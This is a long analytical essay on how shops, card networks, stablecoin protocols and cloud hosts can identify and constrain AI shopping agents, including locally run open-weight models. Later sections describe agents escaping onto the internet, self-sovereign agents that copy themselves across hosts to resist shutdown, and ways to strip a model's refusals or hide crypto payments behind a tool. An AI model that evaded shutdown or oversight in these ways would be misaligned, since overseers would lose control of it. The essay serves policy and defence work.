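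Perplexity accuses Amazon of a similar motive. It called the lawsuit an attempt to protect advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" in Amazon's store, The Indian Express reports. It also told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Perplexity has an interest in saying so, and Amazon says its concerns are security and a "degraded shopping experience". But even when the software is safe, a shop that sells advertising loses viewers for its ads if software does the browsing.

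Amazon blocks Muse, while Walmart has a partnership with it, The Indian Express reports. If Muse is too dangerous for Amazon's customers, it should worry Walmart too, so the difference suggests that one shop's refusal is weak evidence that an agent is dangerous. It doesn't prove that Amazon's security concerns are a pretext, because Walmart may have arranged a safer connection than a shared password.

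Shops can also be too willing to serve an agent. They lose money when an agent uses a stolen card or abuses refunds, so they have a reason to stop it. But if someone's agent buys a tracking device to follow a former partner, the shop makes a normal sale and may never hear about the harm.

Banks' interests are probably closer to their customers' in this respect, because banks often have to refund stolen money. JPMorgan Chase also blocks agents from its products, for security and privacy reasons according to Engadget.

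### Admission by partnership

The companies that accept agents do so on different terms. Southwest launched a ChatGPT plugin on 6 October that lets customers search for flights and sends them to Southwest's site to pay. Expedia and Booking are working with OpenAI. Delta lets agents book through a customer's account and holds the customer responsible for supervising them, according to Biometric Update. The table shows what these choices mean for someone with a local agent.

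| Company | Policy on agents | Can a local agent use it openly? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks agents it hasn't authorised, including Muse | No |
| United | Requires written permission; no agreements so far | No |
| Walmart | Has a partnership with Muse | Not through the partnership |
| Southwest | Offers flight search through ChatGPT | Not through the plugin |
| Delta | Accepts agents through the customer's account | Apparently yes |

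Partnerships favour big AI companies because each one takes work to set up, however many customers it brings. For example, if an airline spent $100,000 on lawyers, a security review and a technical connection, and earned an extra $5 from each booking made by the partner's agent, the agent would have to make 20,000 bookings before the airline recovered its costs. OpenAI's agent might make that many in weeks, but the woman with the Qwen model flies twice a year, so no airline would negotiate with her.

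A large partner can also promise to fix faults and pay for damage, and the airline can sue it if it doesn't. Volunteers who publish free agent software can't make these promises, and they don't control what users do with the software. Size doesn't always secure access, though, since Amazon blocked an agent owned by Meta.

People with local agents may qualify for more access than these policies give them. The woman has an account in her own name and can take responsibility for what her agent does, which is all Delta requires.

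Delta's approach also has a weakness, because an agent that uses a customer's login looks the same to the airline whether the customer, her husband or someone who stole her password sent it. Biometric Update reports that the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, recommend giving agents their own time-limited credentials instead of a person's login.

Indicio, a company that sells identity software, proposes that a government, bank or airline issue the traveller a credential, which she would use to authorise her agent. The airline could then check whom the agent was acting for. If the airline agreed to accept the credential, this could suit a local agent well, because the credential identifies the traveller and not the company that supplied her software.

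A ban on all agents also makes dangerous ones harder to find. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 agents try to use a shop and fraudsters run 50 of them. If the shop admits agents that identify themselves, perhaps 900 of the other 950 will do so. That leaves 100 undeclared agents, half of them run by fraudsters, so the shop has good reason to investigate any it catches. If the shop bans all agents instead, perhaps half of the honest owners give up and the rest disguise their 475 agents. The shop then has 525 undeclared agents, and fraudsters run fewer than one in ten of them.

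Arbel and colleagues propose a legal duty to check credentials, but that duty alone wouldn't fix this problem. A shop could find an agent's credential valid and still turn it away because the agent doesn't look at advertisements.

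## Card networks and banks

Visa and Mastercard earn fees on card payments, so they have less reason than Amazon or United to turn agents away. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, and Mastercard's Agent Pay let shops recognise approved agents and take payment from them. Neither scheme stops an agent from typing a card number into a checkout form, as a person would. But however the agent pays, the bank that issued the card usually knows who the cardholder is.

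### What an approved agent shows the shop

Visa's and Mastercard's schemes both build on Web Bot Auth, the method agents use to sign their requests to websites. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that anyone can publish a Web Bot Auth key at their own address, but a shopping agent must register with Visa or Mastercard. They work at Cloudflare, which helped the networks design the schemes. The network keeps the agent's public key in its own directory, so a shop that verifies the agent's signature knows the network has approved it.

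The signature also includes a label showing whether the agent has come to browse or to pay, and a number that the agent uses only once so that a thief who copies a signed request can't reuse it.

At checkout, Visa's protocol adds two more signed items. One links the agent to a customer profile, and the other is a fingerprint of the payment details, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article the law firm FBT Gibbons prepared with help from generative AI. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) explains that if the customer consents, the shop can also receive her email address, phone number or loyalty number.

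The agent pays with a token, a substitute card number that the network can match to the real card. Under Mastercard's Agent Pay, the agent enters a token code in the shop's ordinary card fields, so the shop doesn't have to rebuild its checkout. Mastercard advertises this as a "no-code approach".

### Who can enrol an agent

Visa enrols the company behind an agent and asks for the company's legal name, website, city, country and contact email, plus either a business tax number or details of its acquiring bank. The company must also register its keys with Visa and pass security and certification checks. Visa must approve each step from the first test system to live payments, and connecting to that first system takes about ten business days.

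The customer then enrols her card by giving the company her card number and security code, and Visa issues a token. The issuer, the bank that gave her the card, may ask her to prove it is hers by entering a one-time code or approving the request in her banking app. Finally, she sets up a passkey, a cryptographic key tied to her phone or computer, which she typically unlocks with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN. If the passkey set-up fails, the agent can't buy anything for her unless Visa has approved an exception.

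A large AI company can meet these requirements. Visa has announced a partnership that will let OpenAI's agents make payments within limits the user sets, according to Digital Watch's *Visa expands AI and stablecoin tools for programmable commerce* (2026). But the woman who runs a Qwen model at home isn't a company, and nobody would go through certification just to buy a chair. Visa also lets an "Agent Enabler" connect to its systems on behalf of smaller agent companies, but the enabler must still supply a legal name, website and business details for each one.

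A software company could enrol and let its customers use whatever model they like at home. But it couldn't safely put its signing key on thousands of home computers, because one dishonest customer could copy the key and sign requests in the company's name. It would probably have to sign requests on its own servers. As with a rented browser, the company would then see what each customer's agent bought and could stop signing its requests.

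### A $200 purchase by two routes

Suppose the woman asks her agent for an office chair, and it finds one for $200. First assume a software company has enrolled the agent with Visa and she has added her card. The agent signs its requests to the shop, which checks the signatures using the key in Visa's directory. The woman uses her passkey to approve a purchase of up to $200. Visa then releases a payment credential to the company, and the agent passes it to the shop. The shop sends the charge through its bank to Visa, which matches the credential to her card and asks the bank that issued the card to approve the charge.

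On the second route, the agent opens the same shop in her usual browser, types her name, address and card number, and places the order. The charge goes through the same bank and network. The issuer may ask her to confirm it through 3-D Secure, the system behind the codes that banks send for online purchases. If so, she types in the code herself.

| Step | Who is looking | Enrolled agent | Typed card number |
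|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | Shop | A Visa-approved agent is browsing | Someone is using a browser on a home connection |
| Checkout | Shop | The agent is paying for a particular customer | A customer has entered a name, address and card number |
| Payment | Network | The token belongs to a registered agent company, and the customer approved up to $200 | A shop is charging $200 to a card |
| Approval | Issuer | A known customer is paying, probably through an agent | A known customer's card is paying an online shop |

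The least certain entry is what the issuer can see about an enrolled agent. Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* claims that everyone involved in an Agent Pay purchase can recognise that an agent took part, but the card networks have no common marker for this yet. EMVCo, the technical standards body that the networks jointly own, says it may include one in future publications.

On the second route, nobody learns that an agent was involved. Whichever route is used, nobody learns that the agent runs on Qwen or whether the woman has altered the model.

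The issuer has some chance of noticing an agent when it runs 3-D Secure, a check that can compare up to 150 pieces of information about the device and the customer's behaviour. FBT Gibbons thinks agents will often fail this check, because their requests come from data centres, they don't type like people and they can't receive a code by text message. That is plausible for an agent on a company's server. But the woman's agent uses the same computer and internet connection as her earlier purchases, and she is there to enter the code. If the bank sends the code by email and the agent can read her inbox, the agent can enter the code itself. The issuer might notice that the agent fills in the form unusually fast, but password managers also fill in forms quickly.

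### Where enrolment is compulsory

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that Visa requires companies that let users place orders through AI agents to register with it, enforce the limits their users set and keep records of what those users authorised. FBT Gibbons says that Visa's public rulebook, as of April 2026, requires agent payments to follow Visa's identity checks and use its tokens.

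Mastercard's position is less clear. PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* quotes product documentation claiming that only registered agents can transact. But FBT Gibbons found nothing about agents in Mastercard's public rules for processing payments, so the claim probably describes who may use Agent Pay. It can't be true of all Mastercard payments, since an unregistered agent can type in a card number.

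The registration rule that Goodwin describes applies to companies that offer agent payments. The woman runs her own agent, and her contract is with her bank. Even if a Visa rule covered her purchase of the chair, Visa couldn't tell that she had broken it. Goodwin mentions that banks could limit their risk by forbidding customers to use their cards with agents, but they would have the same trouble detecting violations.

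On 10 September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International announced that they had begun work on a shared "Know Your Agent" framework. It would link each agent to a verified operator, cardholder or business, test it against common security and behaviour requirements, and monitor its transactions. *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (Business Wire, 2026) says each network will keep its own checks. It sets no date for finishing the framework and doesn't require shops to refuse unregistered agents.

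The framework could help people with local agents if the networks accept a cardholder as sufficient backing. The woman's bank could then enrol her agent through its app, without a software company in between. The bank already knows who she is, and it could cancel the agent's token without cancelling her card. This would be far simpler than asking her to register as a business. The requirement to test each agent could still exclude her, because she could change the model after it passed.

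### Why shops keep the ordinary checkout

If the networks made enrolment compulsory for everyone, shops would still have to tell an agent's typing from a person's or stop accepting typed card numbers, which few could afford to do. In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents had made live purchases from independent European merchants. More than 30 card issuers took part but only four merchants did, according to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*. At almost every other shop, the ordinary checkout is probably the only one an agent can use.

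A shop can also tolerate a lot of fraud before it would be better off refusing unsigned orders. Suppose it buys the chair for $180 and sells it for $200, earning $20 on an honest order. If a thief pays with a stolen card and the shop has to return the money, it loses the $180 chair. Nine honest sales cover one theft, so ignoring fees and staff time, the shop makes money as long as fewer than one order in ten is fraudulent.

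Goodwin notes that shops with too many disputed charges risk penalties, or even losing the companies that process their card payments. This gives shops a strong reason to look for stolen cards but little reason to look for agents as such, since an honest agent's order is as profitable as anyone else's.

The networks could be stricter and require a passkey for every online purchase. That would stop many thefts, because someone with only a stolen card number doesn't have the victim's phone. It wouldn't stop the woman's agent, because she would touch the fingerprint sensor when the agent reached the payment page. The bank would then know that she had agreed to pay $200, which is more useful for preventing theft than knowing whether software filled in the form.

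### Who pays for a mistake or a theft

Suppose the agent orders the wrong chair. Under US law the woman will struggle to claim that the payment was unauthorised, because she gave the agent her card details. Goodwin explains that the law presumes a debit card payment is authorised in that situation, even if the agent went beyond her instructions. A credit card payment counts as authorised if the agent appeared to have authority. A credit card customer can still dispute goods that she didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. If she succeeds, the shop usually bears the loss.

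None of this depends on whether the agent is enrolled. Enrolment matters more for what she and the shop can prove. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is also meant to help with proof, by producing a signed record of what the user authorised. FBT Gibbons describes an "Intent Mandate" and a "Cart Mandate", signatures that tie the purchase to the user's stated limits. For the chair, the first might record that she wanted an office chair for at most $200, and the second that the basket held this particular chair at this price. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) connects the protocol to whether the agent stayed within its authority, which is the question courts ask when someone buys through an agent. In March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a standard with a similar purpose.

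A signed record could show that an agent had overspent, or that hidden text on a web page had changed the order, but it won't settle every dispute. Goodwin describes a flight that meets all the user's conditions but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The record would show that the agent followed its instructions, but the user would reply that they obviously didn't want a connection they couldn't make.

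With a local agent, it may also be unclear who signed the record. If the agent can use a signing key stored on the woman's computer, it can approve its own purchases. A key that works only when she touches a fingerprint sensor gives better evidence that she agreed.

Theft is simpler, because a cardholder clearly hasn't authorised a stranger's agent. The shop usually bears the loss when someone uses a stolen card online. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* says payments that use its passkey service can qualify for a "liability shift", which moves such losses from the shop to the card issuer. Shops therefore have a good reason to welcome enrolled agents, but little reason to refuse others.

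According to Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, it is still largely unresolved how the shop, the card issuer and the agent company should divide losses that don't come from straightforward fraud. TinyFish quotes a Visa rule that holds cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". If the quotation is accurate, Visa expects customers to bear the risk of their agents' mistakes, though its rules can't override consumers' legal rights.

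### What the bank already knows

Know your customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who their customers are. In the United States, a bank needs "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of the customer", according to guidance from the Federal Reserve (2026) and other agencies. So if the woman's agent buys a tracking device and she uses it to follow someone, the police can go from the shop's order to the card payment, and from there to the issuer and her name. They don't need an agent credential to find her, though a signed instruction might later help a court decide whether she or the software chose the device.

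A stolen card number leads the police to the victim. Enrolment offers better protection because trying to enrol a stolen card often sends a code to the owner's phone. The thief then needs access to the phone or has to persuade the owner to read out the code. But he can avoid this check by having his agent enter the card number at a shop that doesn't ask for a code.

Accounts that people open for someone else are a problem on both routes. A student might open an account with her own passport and sell a criminal the use of the account for $300. The bank's identity check passes because the passport is genuine and belongs to her. She can enrol the card, confirm the code, set up the passkey on a spare phone and give it to him. His agent then has a valid credential in her name. The police can trace the account to her, but she may know him only by a username.

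If the criminal opens the account himself in a stolen name, he can give the bank his own phone number and receive any code it sends later. The agent credential then carries the stolen name the bank accepted, so anyone tracing the agent is led to a person who may never have heard of the account.

### Digital identity documents

New US guidance may help banks catch false documents. In September, FinCEN (2026), the Treasury's financial-crime unit, and the staffs of four banking regulators published answers to questions about using digital credentials to identify customers. A bank may accept a mobile driver's licence or another government-issued digital ID as identification if it has the technology to read it (ABA Banking Journal, *FinCEN, banking agencies release FAQs on digital credentials, customer ID*, 2026). The state signs a mobile licence cryptographically, which makes it much harder to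 fake than a photograph of a plastic card, but this would not stop the student, whose licence is real.

The guidance is about people, so it doesn't create an identity for agents. It is stricter about credentials from private issuers, because the bank has to make sure the issuer authenticates people as thoroughly as the bank would. A bank therefore couldn't rely on a private agent registry to identify a customer without first checking how the registry authenticates people.

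The registry could use the same mobile licences, though. A hobbyist with a state-signed licence on her phone might get a credential in minutes, and unlike a free website certificate, it could be traced to a real name. Anyone without such a licence would need another way to register.

### Agents that collect money

The card networks designed their protocols for agents that spend money, but a fraudster also needs to collect money. A fraudster who has a local agent run a fake shop depends on a bank to process the shop's card payments, as the spam pharmacies did.

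If an agent persuades a victim to make a bank transfer, the important check is on the account that receives the money. The bank holding that account can check it without knowing whether the victim was talking to a person or a model. For example, if a student's week-old account receives five large transfers from strangers, the bank can hold the money and ask questions.

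## Stablecoin payments

The payer and the recipient of a stablecoin payment each need a wallet, which is software that holds a private key and signs transfers with it. Neither needs a bank account. The transfers go onto a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Agents can pay this way through x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It suits purchases too small for a card.

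### How an agent pays

Suppose the woman's agent needs a price history for office chairs, and a data service sells it for two cents. She has put $20 of USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle, into a wallet the agent can use.

Cloudflare's *x402* describes the steps. The agent asks the server for the data. The server replies with "402 Payment Required", an old and little-used web status code, along with the price, the token it accepts and the address to pay. The agent signs a transfer of two cents to that address and repeats its request with the signed transfer attached. The server usually passes the transfer to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain. Once the payment goes through, the server sends the data and a receipt.

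The facilitator never holds the money. It is also optional, because a server can check and settle payments itself, according to x402's *Facilitator*.

Nobody in this exchange asks who the woman is. According to Cloudflare's instructions, a client needs "only a crypto wallet", and her computer can create one in a moment. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* states that anyone can build a server, a facilitator or a client. As with a signed web request, the signature proves only that the sender had the key.

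Payments under x402's basic scheme also can't be reversed, so a refund is a new payment that the seller has to make (*Agentic Settlement Protocol*, 2026). A seller paid from a stolen wallet therefore keeps the money, which removes one of the main reasons that shops accepting cards look for thieves.

### How much agents buy

The most quoted figure comes from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. It found that Base, a blockchain Coinbase helped to start, had carried over 138 million x402 payments by the third quarter of 2026, up from roughly 1,500 by the middle of 2025 (reported in Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). Over 87 percent were for less than 10 cents.

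That figure counts payments, and many of the payers aren't agents. Any script can make an x402 payment, and the blockchain record looks the same as an agent's. Some payers also pay themselves. Hodge (2026) tried to remove this traffic in *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for TRM Labs, another blockchain analytics company. He started with 198.9 million settlements on Base and two other blockchains since May 2025, then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

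Hodge used two tests to find agents in the remaining data. The looser test counts payers whose payments average less than a dollar and vary in size, on the theory that an agent shops around while a script repeatedly pays the same price. The strict test also requires this pattern to last for months, and the payer must either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller.

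| Payments counted | Value since May 2025 |
|---|---|
| All payments through known x402 facilitators | $52.7 million |
| After removing self-payments, bulk payments and sellers with few buyers | $25.6 million |
| Payers that pass the looser test for agents (7.5%) | About $1.9 million |
| Payers that pass the strict test (0.6%) | About $150,000 |

Hodge estimates the agents' combined spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

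The true figure could be much higher. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that buys from one service at a fixed price looks like a script in his tests. He also counts only known facilitators, which leaves out sellers that settle payments themselves. Counting every transfer of the right technical form would include those sellers, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) warns that it would also include transfers unrelated to x402.

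Other attempts to clean up the data also give small totals. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's adjusted volume since launch at about $15.0 million. The analytics firm Artemis judged about half of x402 transactions to be artificial, and Forkast cites estimates of real volume between $28,000 and $40,000 a day. These figures include payments by ordinary scripts, so they don't contradict Hodge's much lower estimate for agents.

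Most of the services on sale are meant for software to use. Grigera Naón lists computing power, live web data, security checks on code and answers from more capable AI models. Agentic.Market advertises "thousands of services" that an agent can pay for per request, without an account. One checks whether a crypto wallet is on the US sanctions list. According to Hodge, much of the money spent in late 2025 went on speculation, including what looked like the creation of meme tokens.

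### Exchanges

The woman probably used money from her bank account to buy her $20 of USDC from an exchange. US exchanges have to identify their customers, much as banks do. Sanctions law also requires them to act on what they know. In 2023 the crypto platform CoinList paid $1.2 million to settle a case about transactions involving Crimea. Baker McKenzie's *CoinList pays $1.2 million to settle potential liability* (2023) reports that the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US sanctions, said the case showed the importance of using all available customer information in screening.

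If the agent does something illegal, an investigator can trace the $20 back along the blockchain to the exchange and ask for her name. Most operators add more money later, which gives investigators more chances to trace them. Grigera Naón reports that around 90 percent of the active wallets Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days. These deposits help only if they come from an exchange that verifies its customers' identities.

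An operator can also get tokens by taking payment in stablecoins, buying them from an acquaintance for cash, or swapping one token for another on a decentralised exchange, which is a program on a blockchain rather than a company with customer accounts.

A tax study gives a rough idea of how much crypto activity bypasses exchanges. Under the international Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), crypto businesses report their customers' transactions to tax authorities. Chainalysis found that only 14 percent of the $457 billion in taxable activity on six blockchains in 2025 fell under CARF, according to The Block's *Chainalysis says global crypto taxable activity topped $457 billion in 2025* (2026). The rest included trades on decentralised exchanges, transfers between individuals, and payments. These figures cover gains and income, so they don't give the share of agents' payments that an exchange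 could trace.

### Issuers

Circle could in principle reach almost every x402 payer, because USDC accounted for 99.6 percent of the value in Hodge's data. It can freeze the USDC at any address, wherever the key is. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens and to freeze them when lawfully ordered. Circle also acts against wallets it hosts for customers if they deal with a sanctioned address, according to its *Compliance requirements*.

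Circle can freeze a wallet without knowing who owns it, but someone has to tell it which address to freeze. Circle also has to act quickly, because the wallet may be empty by the time a victim complains the next day. Grigera Naón reports that by the third quarter of 2026, the median new wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit.

An operator can limit his losses by splitting his money among many wallets. If he divides $1,000 evenly among 100 wallets, each frozen wallet costs him $10, and a new one is free. But the transfers that fill the wallets are public, so an analyst may be able to link the wallets to each other. He could also keep his savings in ether, a crypto token that no company can freeze, and swap a little into USDC whenever the agent needs to buy something.

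### Facilitators and wallet companies

Coinbase runs the best-known facilitator. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* describes checks that reject sanctioned addresses and addresses that look risky because of their past dealings. It reports more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million, about half of Hodge's unscreened total in both number and value.

The seller chooses the facilitator, so a buyer with a blacklisted wallet has to find a seller that uses a more lenient one or move to a new wallet. One lenient facilitator, xpay, lists the lack of sanctions screening among its own disadvantages and doesn't require sellers to register for a key. But Coinbase expects some private facilitators to add their own identity checks.

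US sanctions law applies to an American facilitator as it does to any American company. It is less clear whether a facilitator has to identify its customers as an exchange does, because a facilitator never holds their money. Screening a wallet's address doesn't identify its owner. A new wallet funded from a legitimate source will pass, and so will a scammer's wallet if nobody has reported the money in it yet.

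Companies that supply wallets can add another check. Privy's *Sanctions screening for x402 payments* shows app developers how to block payments to sanctioned sellers before the wallet signs anything, but each developer still has to work out what the law requires. A wallet that someone runs on their own computer has only the checks they install.

### Merchants that ask for proof

A seller can also ask the agent to prove whom it represents. In June 2026, the identity company Proof released a protocol for this called x401, named after another web status code, "401 Unauthorized".

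Suppose a business lets agents sign rental agreements and wants to know who is behind each one. When a woman's agent makes a request, the server responds with a 401 error and a description of the credential it needs. The agent forwards the description to her identity wallet, which holds her credentials and is separate from the wallet that holds her money. She authorises the identity wallet to release a signed mandate that states what the agent may do for her. The agent sends the mandate to the business, which checks it and proceeds. Forkast describes this as a chain from a verified person to the mandate, the agent and the merchant.

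Proof's own service checks people to a US government standard called IAL2 (Biometric Update, *'Age of agentics' prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*), which involves a government ID and a biometric check (Daodu, 2026, *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*). The protocol doesn't require businesses to use Proof, and a business can ask for less than a name, such as proof of age.

This suits people who run agents at home better than the card networks' schemes do, because they don't have to register as a company. But a business could still exclude them, because Proof's *x401* requires each business to decide which kinds of agent identifier it accepts. A cautious business might accept only those of well-known companies.

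No US law requires sellers to use x401 or anything like it. A service that sells data for two cents has little reason to, since most buyers would go elsewhere rather than show a passport to get a price history. The protocol makes more sense for contracts and large purchases, where the seller may need to know whom to sue. It also can't distinguish a genuine customer from a student who has sold a criminal the use of her identity.

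### Would strict payment rules push agents into crypto?

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, who also propose a registry, worry that agents might amass large sums faster than regulators can respond, either because a criminal told them to or, in future, of their own accord. One answer would be to limit the payments agents can make and freeze accounts that belong to rogue agents, but they warn that overly strict rules could drive agents to less regulated systems. They consider crypto particularly dangerous because it has almost no barrier to entry, no identity layer, no way to reverse a payment and little oversight. An agent shut out of banks could work in the informal economy and keep its earnings in hidden wallets.

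Their description of crypto only partly fits USDC. A wallet is easy to open and a payment is hard to undo, but Circle can freeze the tokens, and the ledger is public enough that outsiders have counted 198.9 million payments. x402 also has ties to the regulated financial industry. Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google are among the 40 founding members of its foundation, according to Grigera Naón.

Payment data so far show little sign that stablecoins are displacing cards. Most x402 payments are so small that the fee on a card payment could exceed the price, so these buyers probably wouldn't have paid by card anyway. Stablecoins also don't help an agent that Amazon or United has refused, because those companies object to the agent however it pays.

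People and organisations with a strong enough motive move into crypto on a large scale. Addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which is under US sanctions, received more than $3 billion in 2025, up from $2 billion the year before, according to Asia Times. But an agent on a home computer would first have to find people and exchanges willing to deal with it, which the Guard already has.

How far displacement weakens enforcement also depends on what the operator wants to buy. Suppose a scammer's local agent persuades victims to send it $10,000 in USDC, and it spends $300 a month on data and on help from stronger models. It could pay for these for 33 months without the money passing through an exchange. If the scammer wants to pay his rent, though, he needs a landlord who takes stablecoins or someone who will give him dollars for them. Exchanges can therefore make it harder for him to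 spend the money on himself, but they can't easily stop him from using it to run more scams.

The worry about displacement is strongest for an agent that doesn't act on anyone's behalf. It has no rent to pay, and its main expense would be the computer it runs on, so it could operate without dollars if a cloud company accepted crypto.

A local agent may need to buy very little. Chainalysis found that the United States accounted for 88.1 percent of the x402 payments for AI model use that it could locate, and China for only 0.1 percent. Its head of research, Eric Jardine, suggested that Chinese developers may be running open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, according to iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026). China's ban on crypto trading could also explain the gap. If Jardine is right, though, payment checks will apply least often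 to the agents that no developer or hosting company can supervise.

### Training agents to refuse crypto

Hadfield and colleagues think that extending KYC rules across the economy would be burdensome and hard to do evenly. As a better starting point, they suggest that AI companies train their agents to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse crypto unless a human explicitly tells them to use it.

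Under the first version, an agent limited to regulated currencies might still use x402, because USDC has a regulated issuer. The second version would cover USDC, and honest users would lose little, because someone who fills a wallet for an agent can easily add an instruction to spend the money.

Either rule could help against an agent that starts gathering money without its owner's knowledge, including a local agent running an unmodified model. The second rule does not stop a criminal owner, even one who hasn't modified the model, because he is the human who gives the instruction.

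If the rule gets in his way, he can retrain an open-weight model until it no longer refuses, as users already do with refusals to help with malware. He may not even need to retrain it, because he can write an ordinary script that makes the x402 payments and give the agent a tool called "get price history" that runs the script. The agent would ask for the data and receive it without any sign that the script had paid in crypto.

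## Cloud hosts and the hardware needed to run open models

An agent that avoids banks by keeping its money in stablecoins still needs a computer to run on. If a cloud company owns that computer, the company can switch it off, even if the agent passes for human on other services. Hosting may therefore be the strongest point of enforcement, but only when the agent needs a model too large for someone to run on a computer at home.

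### Cutting off an agent's computer

Most software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that somebody has to keep paying for the hardware and electricity that frontier language models use. He considers this expense the only built-in limit on how far agents can copy themselves, so any other limit would have to come from human institutions.

Ball's example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The agents got out onto the internet, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, so someone could have unplugged those machines as a last resort. He thinks there will be groups of agents spread across dozens of cloud companies, which nobody could shut down that way.

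Arbel and colleagues make a similar argument, which they call the "resource constraint thesis". An agent needs resources for any goal, and without compute (processing power) it can't run at all. They imagine an agent that secretly copies its weights to a folder on the web. They compare the copy to DNA in a test tube, because it does nothing until someone runs it, and that costs money. They think such a copy would struggle to buy compute if most agents belonged to A-corps, because a seller could enforce a contract against an A-corp but not against an agent with no legal standing.

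The right to sue matters most to a seller that gives credit. A host that takes payment in advance can switch the machine off when the balance runs out, so it has little commercial reason to refuse an unregistered agent with $50 in its wallet. Hosts probably won't keep such agents out unless the law requires them to check registration.

### Agents that pay for their own hosting

Ball takes his idea of an ownerless agent from *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper by Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), including the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. The paper defines a self-sovereign agent as one that works without live human supervision, earns and spends the money it needs, can move or copy itself between hosts so that no single party can easily shut it down, and changes its methods when conditions change.

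An agent starts to pay its own way when its expected revenue over some period covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and failed attempts.

Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite MiniMax M2.5, which its developer says costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. Running an agent all week at that price would cost $168, leaving about $32 for everything else. The earnings figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder, and the running cost comes from the company that sells the model, so both sources have a reason to make their figures look good.

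A more demanding test, the Remote Labor Index, gives agents complete freelance projects such as architectural designs. In 2025 one of the leading agents, Manus, succeeded at 2.5 percent of them. Models have improved since then, and Qu and colleagues argue that an agent only needs to be good at one job that pays more than it costs to do. That is true, but they also acknowledge that few tests measure both what an agent earns and what it spends.

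An agent with plenty of money still depends on its account with a host, and it stops running if the host closes that account. To survive, it has to start copies elsewhere faster than hosts shut them down. If hosts close four copies a week and the agent can open accounts for five new ones, it keeps going. Requiring a verified person for each account might limit the agent to one or two new copies a week, and it would eventually run out.

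An agent might get round this by paying people to open accounts, as a criminal paid the student for the use of her bank account. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can already hire people for physical tasks.

They expect developers to keep a financial interest in the first self-sustaining agents. For example, each copy might keep one wallet for its own expenses and send part of its surplus to another that it shares with the developer. On a public blockchain, investigators could trace those payments from the agent to the developer. A fully independent agent wouldn't leave this trail, but it also wouldn't earn its developer anything. Ball says he has met people who intend to release such agents anyway, some as performance art.

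*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes technology that could make agents harder to control. Decentralised networks sell them computing power, and a sealed part of a processor lets an agent create and store keys that even its deployer can't extract. The paper claims that nobody can stop an agent set up this way, but whoever owns the machine can still turn it off. However, the owner can't see inside to check whether there is a reason to, and copies of the agent on other machines would keep running.

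### Which models need a host

To run an agent without a cloud host, a person needs enough memory for the model. The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes. Users can round the parameters to 4 bits, or half a byte each, but this usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit version |
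|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | One consumer graphics card with 24 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | One data-centre processor with 80 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with eight 80 GB processors |

Open-weight models exist at all three sizes. Alibaba has published Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters, the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss has just under 120 billion, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion.

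The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, which for an agent includes the pages it has read and the steps it has taken. On the 24 GB card, the smallest model in the table leaves 9 GB for this. That may be plenty for buying groceries but too little for a task that involves hundreds of long documents. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which makes them faster, but the rest still have to be available. The owner can keep some of them in the computer's ordinary memory, but the model will then answer more slowly.

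Ball's running-cost argument is weak for a model that fits on a home computer. If the computer constantly draws 500 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour (both invented figures), the agent costs $2.40 a day to run, and a single $500 fraud would pay for almost seven months. If the eight-processor server rents for $24 an hour (also invented), the trillion-parameter model costs $576 a day. Most households could not afford to buy such a server.

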